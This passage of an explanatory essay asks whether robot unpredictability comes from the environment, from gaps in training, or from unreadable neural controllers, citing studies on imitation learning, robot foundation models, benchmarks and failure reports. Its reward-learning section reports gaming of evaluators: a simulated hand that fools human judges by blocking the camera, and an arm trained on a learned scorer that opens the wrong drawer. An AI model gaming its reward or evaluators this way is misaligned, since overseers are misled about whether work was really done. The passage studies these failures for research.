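So a robot's behavior can be predictable even in a complex environment, at least if the forecast concerns something the feedback controls. Yu and colleagues' arm had no such feedback, and they say their long-term goal is to move away from robots that plan a motion with a simple model and then carry it out blindly. Repetition can sometimes make an outcome predictable too, even when no controller is designed to produce it. When Ma and Rodriguez simulated repeatedly pushing a block across plywood and dragging it back, the block ended up facing the same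 way after fewer than 50 rounds, whatever its starting orientation.

The guarantee depends on how strongly the robot corrects its position and, like other proofs about robots, on assumptions about the world. If the robot corrects only a tenth of its distance at each step, the limit rises from 2W to 10W. If its sensor can misjudge the distance by up to E, the limit in the original example becomes 2W + E, because the robot bases its correction on the wrong distance. If someone moves the robot to another room, the disturbance is far larger than W and the limit no longer applies.

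Feedback also needs time to work. A line-following robot can correct a small deviation at the next step, but a kitchen robot cannot undo a collision with a cook. To prevent such collisions, engineers need to know beforehand how suddenly people can appear and how quickly the robot can stop.

### Heat and paint

The boundary between a robot and its environment can be unclear. Héder describes a driverless car whose processor slows down when it gets hot. On a hot day, the car can do fewer calculations before it has to act, so it may recognise an object less well than on a cool day. The processor is part of the car, but the heat comes partly from the weather, and an engineer could understand every line of the recognition software without knowing how hot the processor will be.

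We can handle this case by including the processor's temperature in the state x. An engineer who knows the temperature and the camera picture can then reproduce what the car recognised. The car's makers could also cap its calculations at what a hot processor can manage. The car would then behave more consistently, but on cool days it would leave unused some capacity that might have helped it locate a pedestrian more precisely. Héder thinks such a cap makes no sense.

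Héder's other example is a thought experiment, without measurements, about two cars that are identical except for their paint. One is bright yellow and the other pale grey, and the grey one has more accidents because pedestrians do not see it as easily. The paint is part of the car, but it affects safety through the people around it. Both cars would issue the same commands given the same sensor readings, but their readings differ because pedestrians react differently to them.

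Reading the controller would not reveal either problem, so requiring readable controllers would not prevent them. Testing on hot days and with cars of different colours might reveal both.

Simon's argument also depends on where he draws the border between thinker and environment. When he applies his hypothesis to people, he treats the information stored in memory as part of the environment. If we did the same for a learned controller, we might count its ten million trained weights as stored information and therefore as environment. Almost all of the robot's behaviour would then come from the environment, but only because we had classified the weights, which we cannot read, that way.

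## Learning: gaps left by training data and objectives

Training shapes a controller only through the data it uses and the score it optimizes. In a situation that neither covers, the controller still issues a command, but one that nobody chose. A controller that everybody can read may have the same gaps, although people tend to blame surprising results on the network being unreadable.

Suppose the restaurant's robot had a controller with only two learned numbers, a and b:

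braking = a × person + b × white cloth

Suppose a robot brakes with strength a × person + b × white cloth, where "person" is 1 if there is a person ahead and 0 otherwise, and "white cloth" works the same way. In the training recordings, a demonstrator braked fully for every person, everyone wore a white apron, and there was no other white cloth. Any a and b that add up to 1 therefore fit the recordings. Training might return a = 1 and b = 0, which is what the owner wants. It might also return a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, and the robot would then brake at a fifth of full strength for a cook in black. Anyone can read the two numbers, but the gap comes from the recordings, and adding one of the demonstrator braking fully for a cook in black would close it.

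Large networks have the same problem. Behavioural cloning looks for the controller π with the smallest average error

(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(y_i), u_i)

where y_i is a recorded sensor reading, u_i is what the demonstrator did, and ℓ measures how far the controller's command is from that. Only the N recorded readings appear in the sum, so two controllers that agree on those readings get the same score, whatever they do elsewhere.

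Researchers had described the main kinds of gap by 2020, mostly in simulations, games and programs that do not control robots. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for these gaps in current robot controllers, including foundation models.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Distribution shift can come from a change in the world, such as a cook changing his apron, or from an imitating controller's own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake, the learner may see situations very different from any in the expert's demonstrations, and so make more mistakes.

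Suppose a car has learned to stay in its lane from recordings of a careful driver who kept to the middle. The recordings contain almost no views from the edge of the lane and no examples of steering back from there. If the car drifts slightly towards the edge, its camera shows an unfamiliar view, so its next command is more likely to be wrong and the car may drift further.

Suppose the car issues T commands, each with a chance ε of being wrong while the car is in familiar situations. If mistakes had no effect on later commands, the expected number of mistakes would be εT. In the worst case, every command after the first mistake is also wrong, and the expected number rises to roughly εT²/2, provided εT is small. With ten commands a second and ε = 1/10,000, a minute of driving would produce an average of 0.06 mistakes in the first case and about 18 in the second.

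The line-following robot that halves its distance from the line at every step avoids this, because its rule covers every distance. A controller that learned by imitation may have no useful response to errors its demonstrator never made. The 2010 paper's remedy is DAgger, an algorithm in which engineers let the learned controller drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations the controller gets into, add the answers to the training data, and train again.

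In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) found a related gap when training a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. With one type of controller, Diffusion Policy, the arm never left its rest position in 96% of runs. The training recordings began with a pause before the demonstrator moved. When Cowling cut these pauses and retrained the controller, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. He compares the fault to one in self-driving cars. If stopped cars in the training data usually stay stopped, the controller may fail to set off again.

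Before testing a robot, engineers usually compare the controller's commands with the demonstrator's in recordings kept out of training. This check missed the fault because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The controllers trained on the pauses even had the lowest error in the study, partly because Cowling scored them over shorter stretches of movement. His results come from one task on one arm, but they show how the recordings used for checking can lack the same situations as the training recordings.

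Robot foundation models also have trouble when their surroundings change. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ignore irrelevant features of the scene. It beat the best alternative by 11.4 percentage points on a benchmark of altered scenes, but still succeeded only 69.1% of the time.

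### The brake light

A controller can also learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive by imitation. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both do well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

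The rule "brake when the light is on" can do well on the recordings. Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds to let a pedestrian cross, and the camera takes 30 pictures a second. The light is on in perhaps 59 of the 60 pictures, so the rule is wrong only once. But when the rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to controllers' inputs in simple simulations and Atari games. In Pong, this reduced the controller's error on new demonstrations but made it worse at the game. They also cite a simulated driving experiment by other researchers. A controller given the car's recent path matched the held-out recordings better than one without it, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied widely.

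Their solution is to intervene. If we switch the brake light on and off ourselves, we find that the driver's braking does not depend on it. Their algorithm trains a network to work with any subset of its inputs. It then finds the right subset by letting the network act, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions.

Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input. Several recent studies find that these models follow misleading cues instead of the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received the instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually infer the task from the image alone. According to *When Vision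 Overrides Language* (2026), such a model may still perform the familiar task when instructed to do a different one in the same scene.

The instruction can also be the misleading cue. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes models that respond to an instruction by repeating a familiar movement or going to a familiar place, even if the object is now somewhere else. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the model GR00T-N1.6 on new combinations of positions and colours. The model went for the correct object 100% of the time when the instruction named a position, but 5% of the time when it named a colour. Guessing would have given 50%. The model had linked the word "red" directly to a movement, such as moving down, without checking where the red object was. Anyone who knows about this link can predict the robot's choice in the colour tests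 very well, even though that choice is nearly always wrong.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such cues to the way researchers assemble training data. They often combine many smaller collections that have little variety within them and differ greatly from one another. If one laboratory always films the same task against the same background, the background identifies the task. Because this cause lies in the data, it would remain even if everyone could read the resulting controller.

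### The hand in front of the camera

In reinforcement learning, gaps can also come from the reward. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place. The reward does not penalize spilling the water over nearby electronics on the way.

Asking people to judge the behaviour does not always help. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network r̂ learned to predict these choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 is

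P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that r̂ gives to each clip. The controller then trained to maximise r̂. With less than an hour of human judgements, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*, which accompanied the paper, describes the best-known failure. A simulated robot was meant to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips preferred this behavior, so r̂ assigned it a higher reward, and training made it more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that the judges could estimate depth. The simulated scene was simple and its physics was known exactly, so a complex environment cannot explain the failure.

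Researchers now also train robots using scores from large pretrained networks. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle drawer of several, using the network Robometer to score each attempt from camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the simulator checked whether the task was complete instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real arm, the Robometer-trained controllers opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

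Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result. If training rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the starting behaviour, the best controller changes the frequency of each kind of attempt according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the controller back. Most failed attempts achieve little and score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher, so training replaces feeble failures with both successes and wrong drawers. An engineer who checked only the success rate would see an improvement.

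Engineers can use the same rule to predict the problem. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while ignoring a decoy. Luo and colleagues scored recorded attempts by the untrained controller and, without reading its weights, predicted which of three arrangements would cause the problem. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

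### Training runs that look equally good

Even with good data and a good score, training may be able to produce many different solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a training process as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found that models which differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, could behave very differently in stress tests. A misleading cue in the data that every good model had to use would not explain this, because it should give all the models the same faults. Their examples came from image recognition, medicine and language.

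Cowling trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to control a robot arm four times on the same 200 demonstrations, with different random seeds. The four controllers' errors on held-out recordings differed by only about 1%, but in ten runs each on the robot, they got the arm to start moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times.

With only ten runs each, some of this spread is luck. Across all amounts of training data, the differences between SmolVLA seeds were somewhat larger than chance would explain (p = 0.04), but those for another controller, ACT, were not. The companion study *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that no SmolVLA seed was consistently better and that the same trained controller scores differently when tested again.

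Other recent results are mixed. *TAVIS* (2026) reports three training runs of the foundation model π0 on simulated tasks. Average success ranged from 23.8% to 38.8% with a fixed camera, and from 46.7% to 54.6% with a camera on the robot's head. The head camera did better every time, but by very different margins. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) reports three training runs with each of four image-processing networks. The networks ranked in the same order every time, and success rates typically varied by less than two percentage points. Those figures are averages over twelve tasks, which could hide larger differences on single tasks. So underspecification probably affects some robot controllers a great deal and others very little.

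### Matthias on machines that keep learning

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. Because makers of learning machines cannot predict this, he concludes, some of the harm these machines cause cannot justly be blamed on anyone.

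Matthias supports the claim about prediction with two premises that are easy to confuse. The first is that the machines keep learning in use. He imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses and stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It later drives into a hole because the ground there looked like ground it had crossed easily. His other examples include a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The second premise is that neural networks are unreadable, because they contain no list of what they have learned.

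The rover example does not depend on the premise that networks are unreadable, because the rover's memory is a list of pictures and difficulty ratings that an engineer could read. The programmer could not foresee the accident because the rover collected these entries on Mars, after the programmer's work was done. The fall is an example of a misleading cue, since the dangerous ground resembled safe ground.

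If the makers freeze the controller, Matthias's premise about continued learning no longer applies. His premise about unreadable networks remains, but he weakens it by accepting that engineers can find out indirectly what a trained network does, by giving it test patterns. He argues that even these tests cannot fully check a system that keeps learning, because it keeps changing. For a frozen controller, his argument therefore reduces to the difficulty of using test results to predict what it will do in untested situations.

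Matthias also concedes that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically. He thinks this is not enough for them to take responsibility for it, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost optimally does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. But by that standard, the makers of many hand-written programs could not take responsibility either, since they cannot rule out every error in a changing environment. His argument may become more important again if robots keep learning for as long as they are in use, which Billard and colleagues list among the field's long-term challenges.

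### What reading the controller would reveal

A critic could accept all this and still blame opacity, arguing that gaps in training do harm mainly because nobody notices them. On this view, anyone who could read a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 would correct the robot before it encountered a cook in black. Billard and colleagues call explainability in robot control "not optional but essential", though their reasons are trust, misuse and responsibility for accidents, not better predictions.

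The brake light example best supports the critic's view. A readable controller would contain the rule "brake when the light is on", and most engineers would see at once that it was wrong. Even partly reading real networks already helps. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), researchers blocked selected connections inside vision-language-action models and found that misleading visual cues affect the planned action in the early layers. They used this finding to design a training method that increases the models' attention to instructions. But researchers can also find misleading cues without looking inside the network, by covering the dashboard or withholding the instruction.

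In the case of the drifting car, engineers who read the controller's rules would learn what it commands at the edge of the lane, including any failure to steer back. They would not learn how often the car gets there, which depends on wind, road surface and other traffic. They would need the training data to see which situations the recordings covered. Agia describes a method that traces a robot's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them most, so that engineers can remove harmful ones.

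Reading the simulated hand's controller might reveal that it moves the hand into the camera's line of sight, but a second camera would show this more easily. The fault arose because the judges could not see depth, which no one could learn from reading the controller. Omissions are even harder to find by reading. The controller of the robot with the cup may contain no rule about water, and a reader will notice this only if they have already thought of spills.

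When training is underspecified, reading a controller would show an engineer which of the many possible solutions its training run produced. She might learn that one of Cowling's controllers would leave the arm at rest, though ten runs on the robot gave much the same information. She would not learn what the next training run will produce. If the restaurant's supplier retrains the two-number controller on the same recordings from different starting values, the value of *a* could change from 0.2 to 0.9, and she would have to read the controller again.

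## Telling the sources apart by experiment

The environment, the training and the unreadable program can each make a robot hard to predict, and most real cases involve at least two of them. To measure how much each contributes, we would change one at a time and count how often engineers' forecasts are wrong.

### Three controllers in two kitchens

Suppose engineers prepare three controllers for a robot that carries plates to a dishwasher. They write the first by hand. The second is trained but still readable, such as a short formula whose numbers come from data. The third is a neural network trained on the same data. Each controller runs the robot in a kitchen with a clear floor and nobody else at work, and in a kitchen full of cooks and crates. Before each run, engineers who have the program, its test records and a description of the kitchen write down whether they expect the plate to arrive.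 The table shows how often their forecasts are wrong, using invented figures.

| Setting | Hand-written | Learned, readable | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly kitchen | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Cluttered kitchen | 20% | 29% | 30% |

Moving from the orderly kitchen to the cluttered one adds 19, 27 and 28 percentage points for the three controllers, an average of about 24.7. The effect of learning is the difference between the hand-written controller and the readable learned one, which is 1 point in the orderly kitchen and 9 in the cluttered one, or 5 on average. The effect of opacity is the difference between the readable learned controller and the network, which is 0 points in the orderly kitchen and 1 in the cluttered one, or 0.5 on average.

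The engineers need the readable learned controller because without it they would know only that the network was 5.5 points worse than the hand-written program, and they might attribute the whole difference to opacity.

The three controllers should have the same sensors. They should also succeed about equally often in each kitchen, because a controller that fails more often can look more opaque than it is. If a robot succeeds on 98% of runs, an engineer who knows nothing else about it can always forecast success and be wrong only 2% of the time. She would be wrong half the time if it succeeded on half its runs. The engineers would also need perhaps 30,000 runs with each controller to tell a rate of 29% from one of 30% reliably.

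### Why there is no single split

The averages don't show that the effect of learning depends on the kitchen, which statisticians call an interaction. Learning adds 1 point of error in the orderly kitchen and 9 in the cluttered one, probably because the training data cover nearly everything that happens in the orderly kitchen, so gaps in the data rarely matter there. The extra 8 points occur only when the gaps and the clutter are both present, so the company could eliminate them by removing either.

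We can therefore divide the error between the causes in more than one correct way. The network in the cluttered kitchen produces 29 points more error than the hand-written program in the orderly one. If the company moves the hand-written program to the cluttered kitchen and then changes the controller, the move adds 19 points, learning adds 9 and opacity adds 1. If it changes the controller first, learning adds 1 point, opacity adds none and the move adds 28.

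The result also depends on what we compare. If we compared two orderly kitchens that differed only in wall colour, the setting might have almost no effect, and learning would then look like the main cause. If the readable controller were a crude formula that often behaved erratically, the network might be easier to predict, and the measured effect of opacity would be negative. A claim that the environment causes most of a robot's unpredictability is therefore incomplete unless the environments and controllers are specified.

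### Readable formulas that fail

Real experiments fill in parts of this table. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) compared readable and unreadable controllers on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing up and hold upright. At every step the controller loses points for the pendulum's distance from upright, its speed and the motor's effort, so a perfect score is 0.

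They trained a large network by reinforcement learning, then searched for short formulas that imitated it and tuned the formulas' numbers. They also trained a network of only ten neurons to imitate the large one, and tested a formula that other researchers had published:

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

Here a is the motor command, θ is the pendulum's angle from upright and ω is how fast it turns.

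The change of setting was tiny. A simulator approximates continuous motion in short time steps. At each step, the simulator used for training updates the speed and then uses the new speed to update the position. Another common type uses the old speed to update the position. The table shows average scores over 100 runs in each simulator, with the same time step.

| Controller | Training simulator | Other simulator |
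|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Best formula by Cyranka and colleagues | −165 | −659 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Large network | −149 | −138 |

The published formula and the large network score almost the same in the training simulator. In the other simulator, the formula's score drops by 553 points and the network's rises by 11. The effect of changing simulators therefore depends on the controller, and in this case the readable formula is less robust than the network.

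Cyranka and colleagues traced the losses to "persistent solutions", runs in which the pendulum never settles upright. They searched by computer for the starting positions with the worst outcomes, then proved that the bad runs were real, using arithmetic that tracks every possible rounding error. Under some formulas the pendulum repeats the same cycle forever, in one case even in the simulator used for training, and the average scores did not reveal this.

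A reader can find one of the failures in the formulas that Cyranka and colleagues built for the pendulum. Every term contains sin θ or ω. Both are zero when the pendulum hangs straight down without moving, so the motor does nothing and the pendulum stays there. The penalty in that position is π² per step, or 9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which equals the worst loss they report for a formula in the training simulator. The large network's worst loss there was 426.4. In practice, a slight nudge would set the pendulum swinging. The endless cycles are much harder to find by reading, because they depend on how the formula and the physics interact over many steps.

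Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but their evidence comes from two small simulated problems and is mixed. In one of them, a cart that must balance a pole, the large network's worst run in one simulator with a shorter time step scored about −396,000, compared with about −11,000 for the formula. The formulas were also much simpler than the network, not just more readable, so their simplicity may have made them fragile. The study measured the controllers' scores, not how well anyone could predict them. An engineer who knew which simulator came next, and had seen a few runs in it, might have predicted the formula's failures quite well.

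### The same network in altered scenes

Other researchers have kept the controller fixed and changed its surroundings. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten published vision-language-action models on a simulated robot arm that performs tasks such as picking up a can of soup. They created 10,030 altered tasks by changing the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the object layout. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark's official rules allow models to train only on the unaltered scenes.

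One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded on 97.1% of the original tasks. This fell to 92.4% with a new background, 85.8% with different lighting, 77.1% with a new layout, 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% with a different starting pose. The network was equally opaque in every scene, so a change in opacity cannot explain these differences.

How much a change of scene matters depends on the model. Moving the camera cost a model called π0-fast 19.1 percentage points and another, UniVLA, 90.9. It cost OpenVLA-OFT 37.4 points, but 78.5 points in a version without a camera on the robot's wrist. Newer models have different weaknesses:

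- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with altered starting poses, against 98.2% on the original tasks, but only 60.9% with moved cameras.
- The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses 1.6 points when the lighting changes and 78.8 when the camera moves.
- *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 69.7% with moved cameras. Its model describes each movement relative to what the robot currently sees, instead of in fixed room coordinates.

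Fei and colleagues also partly separated the effects of training from those of opacity. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in more varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. They had done nothing to make the network easier to read, so the improvement came from filling gaps in its training.

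Different kinds of clutter can have different effects. Adding unfamiliar objects barely affected five of the models, but moving the object they were supposed to pick up sharply lowered their success. In the kitchen experiment, a few extra crates might therefore matter much less than moving the dishwasher.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of scene changes, using 2,000 runs for each pair. If two changes each leave 80% of the successes and act independently, together they should leave 64%. The model consistently did worse than multiplying the separate effects would predict, so an engineer who had measured each change separately would have overestimated how often it succeeds when both are present.

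### Success rates are not forecasts

*LIBERO-Plus* measures how often robots succeed, but a robot that succeeds less often can be easier to predict. Suppose a forecaster knows a model's success rate in each kind of scene and always predicts the more likely outcome. Her error rate is the success rate or the failure rate, whichever is smaller. The table applies this calculation to four of the models.

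| Model | Success, original scene | Success, moved camera | Wrong forecasts, original scene | Wrong forecasts, moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 2.9% | 40.3% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 14.5% | 33.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 23.5% | 1.1% |

Moving the camera makes OpenVLA-OFT much harder to predict and OpenVLA, an earlier model, much easier, because OpenVLA then almost always fails. But a forecaster needs to have seen results with a moved camera to predict such failures reliably. If she had seen only the original tests and expected UniVLA to keep succeeding, she would be wrong 95.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% if she expected it to fail. A few dozen trial runs with the camera moved would remove most of that error without anyone inspecting the network.

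### Whether explanations help people predict

The most direct way to measure the effect of opacity is to explain the controller to people, without changing it or its setting, and see whether they predict its behaviour better. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 participants watched a simulated rescue team move around a grid of rooms, with an engineer clearing rubble and a medic treating victims. They predicted a team member's next action, read an explanation of its behaviour, and predicted again.

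The best automatic explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation. Someone who was right half the time without an explanation would be right about 80% of the time with one. The effect in this study was much larger than the half point in the invented table.

However, Zhang and colleagues produced these explanations without examining the controller's internals. They recorded what the agent did in many situations and trained a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it. A language model then turned the relevant questions into a sentence or two, providing the short summary that a network's weights lack.

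The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with the best kind of explanation than with explanations that a language model wrote from raw examples of the agent's behaviour, and about 18 times higher than with a plain printout of the decision tree's rules. These ratios suggest that people given the weaker explanations did worse than people given none. Participants still rated the explanations from raw examples about as helpful as the best ones, and they could not reliably tell when an explanation contained false statements.

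An explanation of one action may also do little to help predict the next. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model make the predictions, it was right only 40% of the time in one set of cases where the agent was about to finish what it was doing. The explanation covered the goal the agent was about to reach, but not what it would do afterwards.

Other studies tested whether people learn something general about an agent. In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw explanations for ten situations and then predicted the agent's actions in ten situations without explanations. The explanations described how a situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently. People predicted better after explanations designed for reinforcement learning than after those from an earlier method. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people predicted each action before they saw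 its explanation. Their accuracy varied between situations and did not improve over time.

So good explanations can help, at least for people who know little about an agent in a small artificial world. An engineer with thousands of test runs might gain less, because she already knows much of what the explanation contains. Participants in these studies also predicted only the agent's next action, not whether it would complete a whole task.

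### Falls at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Records of real failures come from messier settings than these simulations. In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of a contest in which robots had to drive a car, open a door, use a drill and cross rubble or climb stairs. Teams mostly programmed these behaviours by hand, and remote operators helped the robots. Few robots fell in the rehearsal, so IEEE Spectrum's reporters expected falls to be rare on the first day, according to its *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Instead, many robots fell, some several times.

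Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, asked the teams what had gone wrong. The causes were varied:

- All of the top six teams reported major errors by their operators, each leading to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.
- One robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it left the rough terrain.
- The winning team had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.
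- Three teams had software bugs that they had missed despite extensive tests in simulation and on copies of the course.

Atkeson and colleagues add that robots often fall because they push or pull themselves over, and that researchers have paid too much attention to pushes from outside. They also list sources of error in their own models of simple robots, including friction that changes with leaking oil and dust, parts that bend, and heat and humidity. In the control loop's notation, these errors are mistakes about the physics f.

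The contest shows that hand-written programs can surprise the people who wrote them. It does not show that the environment was entirely to blame, because the bugs were in code that the programmers could have read. It is also weak evidence of how common each cause was, because the teams volunteered their accounts and the researchers who compiled them had competed in the contest themselves.

### Disengagements of self-driving cars

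California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every disengagement, a failure in which control passes to the human driver. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analyses reports on 144 cars that had driven 1,116,605 miles. It attributes 64% of the 5,328 disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what to do.

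The strength of this evidence against the learned software depends on how the researchers assigned causes. Their program sorted the companies' brief notes into categories by searching for key phrases. It filed a Waymo note that mentioned "a recklessly behaving road user" under machine learning and design, with the tag "Environment". Counting reckless drivers as part of the environment instead would give a figure lower than 64%.

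A Waymo car was giving way to a pedestrian at a junction when its test driver took over as a precaution and braked. A car changing lanes behind it then hit it. The other driver was legally at fault, but Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failure to the learned perception system, which did not detect in time how the traffic was developing. Both views can be right, because legal blame is a separate question from what a better car might have done.

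Disengagement rates are also hard to compare. In the 2015–16 reports, Mercedes-Benz had one disengagement for every 1.7 miles and Waymo one for every 1,244. But the companies drove on different roads and kept their records differently, and Bosch reported all its disengagements as planned tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes disengagements the car starts after detecting a problem from those the driver starts when the car has detected none. Drivers' ability to supervise also changes as the cars improve, so the number of disengagements can change for reasons unrelated to the software.

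Later analyses use other categories. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study of reports from 2017 to 2021 that lists human error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and road problems. None of these categories corresponds to opacity, and no report records whether anyone had forecast the failure.

In recent work on robot arms, Agia traces failures back to training demonstrations. This method cannot show how much training contributes to failures, because it looks for causes only among the demonstrations. Agia also describes monitors that warn of a failure while the robot is working, when its behaviour becomes inconsistent or the task stops progressing. The monitors need no examples of past failures, and they improve short-range forecasts by watching what the controller does.

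### What "perception error" leaves open

Many failure reports give only a label such as "perception error", meaning that the robot misjudged its surroundings. *When neuro-robots go wrong* (2023), a review of robot failures, describes a Japanese hotel whose robots mistook snoring for a request and woke the guests. The review treats such failures as a reason to make robots explainable. But the designers may never have considered snoring, or the training recordings may have included none. A microphone across the room may also pick up too little to tell a snore from a mumbled question.

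Similarly, when the kitchen robot hits a cook and its log reads "person not detected", the log doesn't show whether the controller's opacity contributed. If steam covered the lens, a hand-written program would have missed him too. If the training data included only white aprons and his was another color, a readable learned controller might also have missed him. Opacity contributed only if engineers who could read the controller would have foreseen the collision.

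To choose between the explanations, investigators would have to replay the same sensor readings through other controllers and ask whether engineers could have predicted the result. They could do the replay today from stored recordings, at least up to the moment when a different command would have changed the robot's next sensor readings. It is harder to find out afterward what engineers would have predicted, because after an accident people tend to think they would have predicted it.

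### The missing comparison

Each of these experiments covers only part of the kitchen table. Cyranka and colleagues varied the controller and the setting, and measured scores. Fei and colleagues varied the setting and the training data, and measured success. Neither measured predictions. Zhang and colleagues did, but in one simple world and without a range of controllers. An experiment covering the whole table would need engineers to forecast the same outcome before each run, for hand-written, readable learned and unreadable learned controllers, in both orderly and cluttered settings.

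A smaller version would take fairly little work, because *LIBERO-Plus* already provides thousands of altered scenes and tests models that anyone can download. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same test records for one of these models, and explain to only one group how the network works. Both groups would then predict whether the model would succeed in scenes they had not seen. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of opacity, and comparing familiar with altered scenes would show whether that effect grows as the setting becomes less orderly. To measure the effect of learning as well, the researchers would need to build a hand-written controller and a readable learned one that do the same tasks about equally well, which is probably the hardest part of the experiment.

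## Proving limits on a robot's behaviour

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will never do a particular thing, even if they cannot read it. The proof needs the controller's exact weights, a model of the robot and its surroundings, and a property such as "the cart never leaves the platform". The model consists of the physics f, the possible starting states and the largest disturbances w that can occur. If the proof succeeds, the property holds in every case the model covers. Test runs cover only a sample of cases, so they instead support conclusions about how often a robot fails.

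A proof, like a test result, stops applying if the controller keeps learning. The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other companies, covers only systems that finish learning before they go into service.

### A cart on a platform

Suppose a small cart stands on a platform two metres wide, with a wall on one side and a drop on the other. Its distance from the wall is x metres. At every step the controller moves the cart u metres towards the wall, and the wind then blows it w metres away from the wall:

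x(t+1) = x(t) − u(x(t)) + w(t)

The wind never blows towards the wall, so w is never negative. The controller is a neural network with two units:

u(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Here ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks use this function. We want to prove that a cart starting anywhere on the platform (x between 0 and 2) stays on it.

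The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can have. If x is between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) is also between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts u between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. If those were the only limits on u, the cart could be anywhere from −2 to 3 metres from the wall after one step, even without wind, so this method proves nothing useful.

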